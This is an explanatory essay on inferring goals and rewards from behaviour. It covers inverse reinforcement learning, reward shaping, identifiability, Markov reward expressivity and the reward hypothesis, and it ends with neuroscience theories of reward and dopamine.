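The economist Milton Friedman defended such descriptions with the example of an expert billiards player. We can predict his shots very well by assuming that he knows the formulas for the paths of the balls, judges the angles by eye and does the calculations instantly, although he doesn't actually work out his shots this way. If asked how he picks a shot, he may say that he just figures it out. Friedman argued that the prediction works anyway, because a player who couldn't somehow arrive at roughly the same shots wouldn't be an expert. He argued similarly that firms behave as if they maximised expected returns, because those that fail to do so tend to lose money and close.

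Friedman also gave the example of a tree, whose leaves are arranged as if each one sought as much sunlight as possible. Leaves don't seek anything, but the hypothesis makes testable predictions. Foliage should be denser on the south side of a tree, and this difference should shrink or disappear on a north-facing slope. Friedman treated the range of circumstances in which a formula works as part of the hypothesis. The simple law of falling bodies, for instance, works for a ball dropped from a roof but not for a feather.

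The billiards description applies to fewer situations than it seems to. On a level table, nobody could tell a player who really used the formulas from one who relied on practice. If somebody tilted the table slightly, the first player would add the slope to his calculations and play on, while the second would miss for a while.

### Inferring a reward from actions

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a policy and looks for a reward function that would make it optimal, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in their 2000 paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They suggested that a machine could use the method to learn a skill from an expert's demonstrations, and that a scientist could use it to find out what an animal or another natural system optimises. Learning a reward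 function has advantages over copying the expert's actions, because it is usually much shorter than a list of actions and may still apply when the surroundings change.

The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that every policy is optimal for a reward function that gives zero for everything, because no policy can do better than any other. Such a function fits a rat that walks straight to the water as well as it fits one that chases its tail. Ng and Russell's remedy is to pick, from a fixed range of rewards, the function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes the all-zero function, whose margin is zero. The remedy is only a heuristic, because the rat's behaviour doesn't guarantee that its preferences are strong.

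Many later methods assume instead that the agent is noisily rational, which means that it makes mistakes, but less often when they would lose it more expected return. Its probability of taking an action is proportional to $e^{Q}$, where $Q$ is the expected return of that action. The rat that goes to the water seven times in ten would value water above seeds by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, on a scale whose unit depends on how noisy its choices are. The all-zero reward function is ruled out because it predicts that the rat would go to the water only five times in ten. So under this assumption, the frequency of choices gives cardinal differences in value without von Neumann and Morgenstern's gambles. But the method gives wrong answers when mistakes are systematic. If the rat turns right out of habit, the observer will conclude that it values whatever is on the right.

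### Different rewards, same behaviour

Even a perfect agent leaves its reward function open. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, how to rewrite a reward function thoroughly without changing which policies are best. Engineers call the technique potential-based reward shaping, and use it to give an agent hints on the way to a distant goal. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state. Then add to the reward for each step from state $s$ to state $s'$ the term

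$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose a rat lives in a corridor with three places: a nest at one end, the middle, and a heap of seeds at the other end. Reaching the seeds gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Nothing else gives a reward, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The potential is 5 in the middle and 0 at both ends.

| Step | Original reward | Shaping term | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
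| Nest to middle | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Middle to seeds | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | −4 |
| Middle back to nest | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | −5 |
| Waiting in the middle | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 | −0.5 |

Walking from the nest to the seeds originally had a return of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. With the new rewards, the return is 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4), which is also 0.9. From the middle, going on to the seeds was originally worth 1 and waiting for ever was worth 0. They are now worth −4 and −5, so going on is still better by 1. The difference stays the same because the rat gains the potential of each place when it arrives and loses it when it leaves. The potentials therefore cancel, except for that of the starting place, which no later action can change.

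Both halves of the formula are necessary. If the rat got the 4.5 for reaching the middle but lost nothing for going back, its best policy would be to pace between the nest and the middle forever, for a return of about 23.7 instead of 5.4. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a marathon runner with the same problem. If she rewards herself for beating yesterday's time but doesn't penalise herself for getting slower, her best plan is to keep getting slower and then faster again.

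Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other change is safe in every environment, except multiplying every reward by the same positive number. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this part of the result to cases where the designer knows certain things about how the environment works.

Abel and Ho compare rewards to the wording of a sentence whose meaning is an ordering of policies from better to worse. The two columns are then two wordings with the same meaning, like an active sentence and its passive version, so the right-hand column doesn't show that the rat loves the middle of the corridor and dislikes seeds. The wording can still matter to the agent that uses it. A person who wants to eat out less and a person who wants to cook at home more may rank their options identically, but the second can plan more easily, because it is simpler to think of one dish than of all the restaurants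 to avoid. A description fitted to behaviour can't show which of the two goals a person has.

More data of the same kind doesn't remove the ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that a noisily rational expert's behaviour determines the reward function only up to a potential for each state, even if the observer knows the expert's exact action probabilities, the discount rate and how the environment works. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch work out the full set of reward functions that remain possible in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*.

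The observer can narrow down the rewards with an assumption or a new experiment. A common assumption fixes the reward of one action in every state, such as zero for doing nothing, and the other rewards then follow from the action probabilities. An experiment could change how much later rewards count. If the experimenter raises the chance that the session ends after each step from one in ten to one in two, $\gamma$ falls from 0.9 to 0.5. A rat in the middle of the corridor with the original rewards still goes to the seeds, for a return of 1. A rat with the rewards in the right-hand column now waits where it is, because waiting gives a return of −1 and going to the seeds gives −4.

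Changing the corridor can also help if the observer has attached the rewards to actions. Suppose the description gives a reward of 4.5 for stepping forward in the nest, and the experimenter installs a treadmill there and opens a side tunnel to the seeds. A rat with that reward function would walk on the treadmill for ever, while a rat that was after seeds would take the tunnel. Real systems have this problem too. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) recounts how researchers moved an inferred reward function to a new environment and found that the previously harmless ambiguity had become a practical problem. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) catalogues the changes to a reward function that wouldn't show up in each kind of data. These changes don't matter for predicting the same rat in the same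 corridor, but a designer can use the catalogue to check whether they matter for another use.

### Rational, anti-rational or indifferent

So far the observer has assumed that the agent acts well, or nearly well, by the standards of its own reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They split an agent into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. A pair fits the behaviour if $p(R)$ is the policy that the observer sees. For a rat that always goes to the seeds, at least three pairs fit:

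| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| $R$: seeds are good | Rational: picks the action with the highest reward |
| $-R$: seeds are bad | Anti-rational: picks the action with the lowest reward |
| 0: nothing matters | Indifferent: produces this one policy whatever the reward |

Watching the rat in more situations doesn't help, because the observer can extend each pair to cover whatever the rat does next. Any reward function fits the behaviour if the observer can choose the planner freely. This would be a serious problem for a machine that tried to serve someone by inferring what they want. If the machine assumed nothing about the person's planner, then for any policy it followed, there would be a reward function it couldn't rule out under which its shortfall was at least half the worst possible.

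Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists do elsewhere, does not favour the rational pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that fully describes something. Turning the rational pair into the anti-rational one takes two minus signs, so the two have almost the same complexity. The indifferent pair is even simpler. Any pair that fits determines the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy, and the indifferent pair contains little besides the policy.

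They then argue that a sensible account of a human being must be more complex than these. For example, it would have to specify exactly how much an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate, and why it shifts what they will pay for wine by less. In one experiment, the number was the last digits of people's social security numbers. Armstrong and Mindermann support the claim about complexity with examples and call it a conjecture. The minus-sign result doesn't depend on it. Both parts of the argument assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible account is one character long.

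People often agree about what others want and when others have made mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what the paper calls normative assumptions, beliefs about what it is plausible to want and what counts as roughly rational, which observation alone can't supply. Revealed preference rests on a strong assumption of this kind, that people choose what they prefer. Taken literally, it implies that a student who fails an exam she could have passed wanted to fail. Asking her doesn't avoid the problem, because her answer is also behaviour, and an anti-rational speaker would report the opposite of what she wanted.

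Evidence from inside the agent could narrow the possible readings further. If an experimenter found a quantity in the rat's brain that tracked the value of seeds, and could change the rat's choices by altering it, the indifferent reading would be hard to maintain. The sign of the reward is harder to determine, because a system that picks the option with the greatest benefit may be the same system, labelled differently, as one that picks the option with the smallest penalty.

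### Behaviour without a Markov reward

Reinforcement learning usually uses Markov reward functions, which depend only on the agent's latest experience, such as the current state and action. Any fixed routine that picks one action in each state is optimal under some Markov reward function. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) constructs one that gives 1 for the action the routine prescribes and −1 for any other. Patterns shared by several routines are harder to capture with a Markov reward function.

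Imagine a rat that moves back and forth between a light room and a dark room, whatever it does. Each room has a red lever and a blue lever, and the task is to take the same action in both rooms. Two routines do this, red-red and blue-blue, and two don't, red-blue and blue-red. With a Markov reward function, each routine's return is one amount from the presses in the light room plus another from the presses in the dark room. Red-red and blue-blue between them contain each of the four possible presses once, and so do red-blue and blue-red. It follows that

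$$V(\text{red-red}) + V(\text{blue-blue}) = V(\text{red-blue}) + V(\text{blue-red})$$

If each matching routine is worth 10, the mismatched routines together are worth 20, so at least one of them is worth 10 or more. No choice of rewards makes both matching routines better than both mismatched ones. If half the rats in a colony always pressed red and the other half always pressed blue, an observer could explain all of them with one such reward function only if it also made mixing colours optimal.

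In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved that such tasks exist. In their own two-state example, the agent must instead take a different action in each state. They mention "always move in the same direction" on a grid as another example. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. They ran it on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no suitable reward function, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike.

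Adding memory to the state solves the problem. If the rat's state includes the colour it pressed last, a reward of 1 for repeating that colour is enough. Engineers do this with a reward machine, which keeps just enough memory to make a history-dependent reward Markov again. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends reward machines to noisy rewards.

### When the reward hypothesis holds

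Murphy notes that the truth of Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis depends on what one means by goals and purposes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022; final version 2023) works out exactly what the hypothesis requires.

They take a goal to be a ranking of histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions, and of gambles between histories. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some moment on, the histories it produces always rank at least as high. They also let the discount rate depend on the step the agent has just taken. Under these assumptions, a Markov reward function can represent the goal if and only if the ranking meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions and a fifth, which they call temporal γ-indifference. For any single step $t$ and any two continuations $A$ and $B$, the agent must be indifferent between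 two gambles:

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma}(t \cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma}{1+\gamma} B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma}(t \cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma}{1+\gamma} A$$

Here $t \cdot A$ means the step $t$ followed by $A$, and $\gamma$ is the discount rate for $t$. The condition is easier to read in terms of utilities, where it becomes

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[\,u(A) - u(B)\,]$$

Putting the same step before two continuations may shrink or remove the difference between them, but can't reverse it. The lever task breaks this condition because red in the dark room is better than blue after red in the light room, but worse than blue after blue in the light room.

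If the reward may depend on the whole history, the four original conditions are sufficient. The reward for each step is then the amount that step adds to the utility of the history so far. But calculating it requires remembering the entire history, which may be impossible for both the agent and the observer.

Goals with a hard limit break independence, one of the original four conditions. Suppose a rat wants as many seeds as possible while keeping its risk of meeting the cat at 10% or less. A safe path offers one seed at a risk of 10%, a dangerous path offers three seeds at 20%, and staying in the nest offers nothing at no risk. The rat prefers the safe path. Now suppose a coin flip determines whether the rat takes its chosen path or stays in the nest. The safe path then gives half a seed on average at a risk of 5%, while the dangerous path gives one and a half at 10%, which is within the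 limit. The rat now prefers the dangerous path, which violates independence because both paths were combined with the same alternative at the same odds.

Researchers disagree about what to conclude from such cases. Bowling and colleagues observe that limits of this kind don't always fit their notion of a goal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that accepting the hypothesis means ruling out goals that an agent can't compare or can't measure against each other. A judge who neither ranks justice and mercy nor is indifferent between them has no reward function in this sense, and neither does a rat whose drives lead it to choose A over B, B over C and C over A.

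People often violate the conditions too, as in Allais's lottery. Bowling and colleagues answer that a goal can be rational even if the behaviour in pursuit of it isn't. This is a fair defence of reward as a way for designers to specify goals, but it doesn't help an observer who has only the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that such an observer can't separate the goal from the mistakes without further assumptions.

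### Triviality, and how to give the description content

Including more information in the state removes most of these failures, but it also makes the description much less informative. If the state includes the whole history, a reward of 1 for the action the agent actually takes next, and 0 for any other, makes any deterministic behaviour optimal. A rat running in circles maximises a reward for running in circles, and a stone maximises a reward for lying still. Describing outcomes in more detail has the same effect. If a man prefers one dish to another only when a third is on the menu, an observer can remove the inconsistency by counting the menu as part of what he chooses. The claim that something maximises some reward function is then true of everything and explains nothing. To answer this triviality objection, anyone who uses the descriptive reading has to say what would count as a bad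 fit.

One answer that seems reasonable is to credit an agent with a goal when the goal makes the description of its behaviour shorter. The trivial reward function copies the behaviour, so for a chess program it would list a move for every position. "Win the game", together with a search procedure, is far shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument weakens this answer. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, and the shortest program that produces the list of moves may well be "search for a win and write down the moves". The trivial function would then be about as simple as the real one. So compression can show that behaviour has a pattern but, without further assumptions, not which part of the pattern is the goal.

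Predicting behaviour in new situations is a harder test for a reward function, as when Friedman's hypothesis about leaves is applied to the northern slope of a hill. The trivial function fails because it has no entry for situations in which nobody has yet observed the agent. Two serious candidates can also make different predictions, as "get the coin" and "reach the end" did for the game-playing agent once researchers moved its coin. If a fitted function fails in a new environment, there may be no stable goal, or the observer may be using a type of reward function too limited to express the agent's goal. Abel and colleagues show that a task can have a suitable Markov reward function in each of several environments while no single function works in all of them.

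*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a score for how well a utility function predicts a policy. Take a mouse that chooses between two arms of a maze, and a utility function that gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 otherwise. For each average utility that the mouse could achieve, the method finds the most random policy that achieves it. It then picks whichever of these policies best predicts what the mouse actually does, and the score is the improvement over guessing at random. In this simple case, the calculation gives:

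| Mouse finds the cheese | Score |
|---|---|
| 10 times in 10 | 1 bit |
| 7 times in 10 | 0.12 bits |
| 5 times in 10 | 0 bits |
| Never | 1 bit |

The score reflects how unlikely it is that the mouse succeeded or failed by accident. A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the maximum score, because the goal of getting as little cheese as possible predicts its behaviour perfectly. The paper acknowledges that one might prefer to give such a mouse a negative score, but that requires deciding whether seeking cheese or avoiding it counts as pursuing the goal. This is the same ambiguity between a reward function and its negative that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

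Computation is another obstacle. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu (2024) argues that the most rigorous definitions of goal-directedness are hard to apply outside the laboratory, and proposes a simpler one, which was tested in toy environments.

If the observer doesn't know the utility function and searches all possible ones for the best predictor, the measure becomes trivial again. A function that gives 1 only for what the agent actually does predicts any deterministic policy perfectly and earns the highest possible score. To avoid this, the observer has to decide in advance what the utility may depend on, for example where the cheese ends up but not which way the mouse turned. A bad fit is then possible, so a good fit is evidence that the agent's behaviour is organised around the chosen variable. Researchers who fit utility functions to language models' choices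 have to make the same kind of decision.

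## What plays the part of reward in humans and animals

An engineer can look up an artificial agent's reward function in the program that trains it, but nobody can do that for an animal. A computer learning to play Ms. Pac-Man receives every change in the score directly, through an input reserved for reward, whereas a person playing the same game sees a number on a screen and may or may not care about it. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, point out that there is no score outside a game. An animal receives the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace as a sensation, and its own brain has to determine what that sensation is worth, a problem they call the reward paradox.

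### Two jobs for one quantity

In a May 2026 talk at UMass Amherst's *First Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium*, de Font-Reaulx set out two requirements for whatever plays the part of reward. It must supply the signals that update an animal's estimates of value, so it has to be simple enough for the animal to be born with. It must also be what the animal ultimately tries to achieve. Sugar on the tongue meets the first requirement, but few people would accept it as the aim of their lives. They could accept their children's flourishing as that aim, but newborns have no innate way to detect it.

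One way out is to deny that any such aim exists. The two-action agent trained by policy gradient had a reward signal but no optimisation target, and people might be a more complicated version of that. De Font-Reaulx doesn't take this route, because there is evidence that minds contain simple representations of expected value that steer behaviour, and if the brain makes estimates, they should be estimates of something. But a learning rule can produce numbers that work like estimates in an agent that represents no goal, so someone like Turner could reject that last assumption.

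### Innate rewards

The simplest answer, nativism, holds that a few stimuli set off reward signals from birth. Psychologists call these stimuli primary reinforcers, and the usual examples are high-calorie food, sex and bodily harm, which has negative value. Other things, such as a 20-dollar bill or the sound a mouse hears before it gets cheese, get their value from what they lead to.

Some anatomical evidence supports nativism. The hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain that monitors needs such as hunger, connects to the neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger important in learning. Some researchers have called these neurons the "reward retina".

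De Font-Reaulx objects that nativism turns science and love into means of getting more food, sex and safety, which is the old complaint against the theory that people want only pleasure. The second objection, wireheading, is that if the target is the reward signal itself, the best possible life consists of pressing a button that produces it.

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would press a lever to get electrical stimulation of their own brains. This is weaker evidence for nativism than it looks, because the stimulation reinforces the pressing whether or not the rat is aiming at the reward signal. People treat compulsive doomscrolling as a problem and can sometimes stop when they think about it.

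A nativist could reply that the target is the food, not the signal, so a button that delivers no food is worthless. But hungry animals will drink water sweetened with saccharin, which contains no calories. Either they mistake it for food, or the reward is sweetness, which is much closer to the signal than food is. The reply also doesn't answer the complaint about science and love.

Another difficulty for any fixed link between stimulus and reward is that the value of a stimulus depends on the person's state and convictions. A hamburger is worth less to someone who has just eaten, which the standard theory can explain by treating hunger as part of the environment. But it is also worth less to someone nervous about an exam, and perhaps nothing to a vegetarian. Juechems and Summerfield remark that moods and moral convictions are harder to treat as part of the environment.

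### Goals that people acquire

Juechems and Summerfield propose that reward comes from goals, including ones that people pick up in the course of their lives. Their example is a student choosing a career. On the standard account of planning, she would have to search an impossible number of futures for the most rewarding one. They suggest that she instead decides to become a lawyer, and that an action then rewards her to the extent that it brings her closer to that. (They take the idea from models of hunger and thirst, where reward is a reduction in the gap between the body's present state and the desired one.)

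One piece of evidence is that taxi drivers who can choose their hours tend to work until they have earned a fixed amount and then go home, even on busy days, when an extra hour would pay unusually well. This is easier to explain if the day's takings are a goal than if each dollar brings its own reward. But Juechems and Summerfield don't claim that goals explain everything people do. For example, people also buy shoes on impulse and eat dessert when they are full.

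The difficulty is explaining how the student came to want to be a lawyer. If she learned that goal, the learning needed some standard of success, which on this view must be another goal. De Font-Reaulx calls this a regress. Juechems and Summerfield recognise the circularity, since reward depends on goals in their theory and so goals can't come from reward. They suggest that simple needs lead to simple goals, which require more complex ones. They also mention friends and advertising, but admit they don't know how people set themselves goals.

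If the student wants to be a lawyer because lawyers eat well, her goal is only a means, and the theory is nativism again. If she wants it because her friends do, there is no regress, because copying a friend doesn't require a standard of success. But it is then unclear why she might reach her goal and still conclude that law was a mistake.

Sripada describes a process that falls between the two in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*. Someone is born with a liking for camaraderie and displays of athleticism. Watching football with their father and friends provides both, and through attachment the Detroit Lions become a source of reward signals in their own right. Sripada suggests, as a first pass, that the brain does this by inferring that the team is the hidden cause of those good afternoons, since it was common to all of them. The innate basis only makes some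 attachments likely in a given environment.

This gives a different prediction from nativism. When cheese stops following the sound, the sound loses its value. Suppose the fan moves to another city and watches alone while the team plays badly. His interest should fade too if the Lions were only a sign of good company, but if attachment has made the team a source of reward, a win should still please him years later. Plenty of fans seem to react this way, although an occasional phone call home after a win could maintain the old association.

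Attachment ends the regress with something unlearned. Sripada argues that this is unavoidable, because a reward function sets the criterion for successful learning, and learning by that criterion can't revise it. A higher reward function could select the lower one, but then the higher one would be fixed instead.

Sripada concludes from this that an agent whose reward function gives 10 for cheese and 0 for grapes can't knowingly and competently choose grapes over cheese. It can choose grapes only by accident or in ignorance. This is close to true by definition, because an agent counts as knowing only if its estimates of reward are accurate, and as competent only if it acts on them without error. Real learners may meet neither condition. The game-playing agent that ran past its coin had been rewarded only for coins, yet it went to the end of the level quite reliably.

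### Reward signals as evidence

De Font-Reaulx's own answer, evidentialism, distinguishes the reward signal from what the animal pursues. The signal is innate and simple, and it updates the animal's estimates of a separate quantity, basic value. The animal pursues basic value, and the signal is only evidence about it. Similarly, light on the retina leads the brain to represent a tree as 20 metres away, but the representation is about the tree, not the retina.

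In the formal model, a hidden parameter $\theta$ fixes the basic value $u_\theta(s, a, s')$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and ending up in $s'$. The agent never sees $\theta$. After each step it receives an observation $o$, whose probability depends on $\theta$, and revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule. The estimated value of a state is then an average over the possibilities, weighted by how likely the agent now thinks each one is:

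$$\hat V(s) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid \text{history})\, V^*_\theta(s)$$

where $V^*_\theta(s)$ is the best achievable value of the state if $\theta$ is the truth.

Suppose a hiker finds an unfamiliar kind of berry. Eating one has a basic value of 1 if the kind is good and 0 if it is worthless, and she starts out thinking these equally likely. Good berries taste sweet 80% of the time and worthless ones 30% of the time. After she eats one sweet berry, the probability that the kind is good is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or about 0.73, which is also her estimate of the berries' value. After a second sweet berry, it is 0.88. But if she learns beforehand that somebody has sprayed the bushes with syrup, good and worthless berries are equally likely to taste sweet, so her estimate stays at 0.5.

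*We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* makes a similar proposal, using the example of a diner who enjoys escamoles, then feels disgust on hearing that they are ant larvae. On reflection, she attributes the disgust to an automatic aversion to insects, which she would feel whatever her values were, and partly returns to her earlier opinion. The paper treats this as ordinary reasoning about evidence, in which finding one cause of an observation weakens the case for another.

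Animals needn't do Bayesian calculations for evidentialism to be true of them. The agent can put the observation where the reward used to be in temporal-difference learning:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,o + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

De Font-Reaulx gives a sufficient condition for this to find the right values, namely that the signal be correct on average for every step:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,o \mid s, a, s'\,] = u_{\theta^*}(s, a, s')$$

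with $\theta^*$ the true parameter. A signal that is 0.5 half the time and 1.5 the other half will do for a basic value of 1, because the errors cancel out. The guarantee also assumes that the agent keeps a separate estimate for every state. In a forum comment, paul dfr describes ordinary temporal-difference learning as the special case in which the signal is perfectly accurate and the agent knows it.

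The learning fails when the signal differs systematically from basic value. Suppose basic value depends on how healthy a food is, but the signal responds to sugar. A salad has a basic value of 1 and a signal of 0.2, while a cake has a basic value of 0.2 and a signal of 1. The agent's estimate for cake settles at 1. The average error between the estimate and the signal is then zero, so eating more cake won't correct the estimate.

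A signal can be wrong on average without changing the agent's choices. If it were exactly double the basic value everywhere, all the estimates would double and the agent would choose the same actions, for the same reason that multiplying every reward by a positive number leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Sugar is a bad signal for health because it ranks foods in the wrong order.

### Whether the evidence account prevents wireheading

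De Font-Reaulx claims that a rational agent of this kind doesn't wirehead, because by pressing the button it would be creating misleading evidence for itself. This argument applies to the hiker, who has a model of where sweetness comes from, but not to the agent that uses the temporal-difference rule, which has no such model. If a button gives a signal of 100, that agent's estimate of the button's value rises towards 100. So the protection against wireheading comes from the Bayesian version, whereas the best-known evidence about how brains learn from reward concerns the temporal-difference version.

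People could have both. De Font-Reaulx describes somebody who wants a doughnut less after reading that it contains 600 calories, but the rival theories can explain that too. A nativist would say that she now predicts harm to her body, and on the goal-based view the doughnut takes her further from being healthy. A better test would be to tell her only that the pleasure is artificial, without implying any bad consequence. If she takes the pleasure as evidence, she should want the thing less straight away. People who know exactly how a drug acts on the brain often keep taking it, which counts against a simple version of evidentialism. Knowing about an optical illusion doesn't make it go away either, but people rarely act on illusions they have seen through.

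Beliefs also affect the pleasure or pain that is supposed to be evidence of value. Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, reports that expecting a wine to taste good makes it taste better, and that expecting pain makes pain worse. An agent that took the better taste as independent evidence that the wine is good would count its expectation twice. Carruthers still defends a view close to evidentialism, on which the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience represents how good or bad something is. The alternative is that pleasantness is a command, "more of this!", aimed at the experience itself. All decisions would then be attempts to secure certain experiences.

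A remaining question is what makes $\theta^*$ the true parameter. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size and need not exist outside the mind. His example is Kurt, who optimises for holiness and whose behaviour we can fully explain even if nothing in the world is holy. That is fair as psychology, but the convergence result assumes a true $\theta^*$. If nothing makes one value of $\theta$ correct for Kurt, his signals can be neither accurate nor misleading, and his estimates have no true value to converge on.

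If evidentialism is right, it should also show in how people treat decisions they can't undo. Paul dfr argues that an agent unsure whether its reward signal is accurate has a reason to avoid irreversible actions, since later evidence might show that what seemed valuable wasn't. An agent that treated the signal as the goal itself would lack this reason for caution.

### Values in the way a mind divides its options

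All these accounts place value in some quantity attached to outcomes. Aronowitz argues that some value lies in how a mind sorts outcomes, and gives the example of Masha, an atheist who grew up in a religious Jewish household. Masha no longer thinks it matters whether she mixes meat and dairy, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" rather than "spicy or mild?", and the question affects what she eats. Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent and in one sense still holds her old values.

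A second case shows how an agent's way of sorting options can work against a value the agent explicitly holds. Hamza always picks the option that is best for birds. He is buying windows and sorts them into single-pane and double-pane, though what matters most to birds is whether the glass has a visible coating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a window with a visible coating kills one bird a year and a window without one kills ten, and that half the double-pane windows are coated but only 40% of the single-pane ones. Double-pane windows then kill 5.5 birds a year on average and single-pane ones 6.4. Hamza orders double-pane and may well get windows that kill ten birds a year each, when he could have asked for coated ones that kill one. Two people with the same reward for saving birds would behave differently if only one of them thought to sort windows by coating.

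The usual explanation is that Hamza cares about birds and plans badly. That kind of explanation may be enough for a robot. If an engineer rewards a robot for getting out of hedge mazes quickly, then picks the map that helps it most for the least computation, the map just reflects the reward. Aronowitz holds that human categories don't arise this way. In one experiment, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. The French speakers were more likely to press when somebody changed direction, as French tends to use a new verb there.

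This is good evidence that people's categories have causes other than their current rewards, but it doesn't show that the categories are values, since nobody thinks French speakers care more about turning corners. Masha's case fits better, because her categories came from things she once valued, but Aronowitz knows of no experiment that has looked for past values in present categories. The remaining argument is about how people improve. Zaid has no interest in birds until he picks up his bird-loving brother's way of sorting the world. If those categories are partly values, he has a reason to start caring about birds, whereas on the usual view he has only acquired useless distinctions. Aronowitz isn't sure readers will agree.

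### The temporal-difference error in dopamine neurons

The biological signal researchers know best is a short burst or pause in the firing of dopamine neurons. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed that this signal carries the temporal-difference error, $\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$.

To see what this means for recordings, suppose a monkey hears a tone at unpredictable times and gets juice, with a reward of 1, one step later. Let $\gamma$ be 1 and the learning rate 0.5, and let the time before the tone always have a value of 0. On the first trial the tone also has a value of 0, so the juice is unexpected and produces an error of 1, which raises the tone's value to 0.5. On the second trial the tone produces an error of 0.5, because the value rises from 0 to 0.5 when it sounds, and the juice produces an error of only 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

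| Trial | Error at the tone | Error at the juice |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Fourth | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| After long training | 1 | 0 |
| After long training, juice withheld | 1 | −1 |

Recordings from monkeys matched the main features of this pattern. Before training, the neurons fired when juice arrived. After training, they fired at the cue and hardly responded to the juice. If the juice failed to come, they paused when it was due. This pause is especially strong evidence because nothing happens at that moment except that a prediction turns out wrong.

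*Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* explains how the burst could change behaviour. The neurons release dopamine into the striatum, a structure that helps select actions. There it strengthens connections that were active just before the reward came, which does not require the monkey to want dopamine. This mechanism is much like the policy-gradient update, in which reward controls the size of a change and the agent's recent activity determines where it occurs.

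The burst also adjusts to the standard deviation of the rewards on offer, according to Schultz (2010) in *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*. An extra 0.1 ml of juice where amounts usually vary by 0.1 ml could therefore produce the same burst as an extra 0.5 ml where they vary by 0.5 ml. This suits a teaching signal, which has to work for small rewards as well as large ones, but it means that nobody can tell from one burst how much a reward is worth without knowing the context.

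### Evidence for a single value

If the brain learns one quantity, its teaching signal should depend on how much a reward is worth to the animal, not on what kind it is. Dopamine does follow subjective worth. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* describes tests that measured monkeys' utility functions for juice and then gave them unexpected extra juice. The same extra amount produced a stronger dopamine response in the steep middle of the utility curve, where it added more utility, than at the flatter ends.

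Hill, Hickman and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine neurons encode trial-by-trial subjective reward value in an auction-like task*, measured how much monkeys valued juice on each trial. The monkeys, which had practised for several years, bid for juice in a kind of auction designed to make honest bidding the best strategy. A bidder whose bid beats a randomly drawn price pays that price rather than the bid, so bidding too high risks overpaying and bidding too low risks losing juice that was worth the price. The monkeys' bids for the same amount of juice varied from trial to trial, and their dopamine responses varied with the bids, even though the monkeys knew the amount in advance.

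These experiments used only juice. In 2014, Armin Lak, William Stauffer and Schultz compared different kinds of reward. Most of their study used various juices and levels of risk, with recordings from 77 neurons in two monkeys. In a harder test, one monkey chose between cues for different volumes of juice and amounts of banana, which showed how much it valued each. The team then showed the cues one at a time while recording from 19 dopamine neurons, and concluded that the neurons encoded value across both kinds of reward.

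In *Reward Bases* (2024), Millidge, Song and colleagues, including Lak, reanalysed the data from those 19 neurons. The monkey's two favourite rewards were 0.9 ml of juice and 1.5 g of banana. If every neuron carried the same error, a neuron that responded strongly to the cue for one should have responded strongly to the cue for the other. But across the 19 neurons, the correlation between the two responses was slightly negative but close to zero. Two neurons fired well below their resting rates when the monkey saw the cue for banana, its second-favourite reward.

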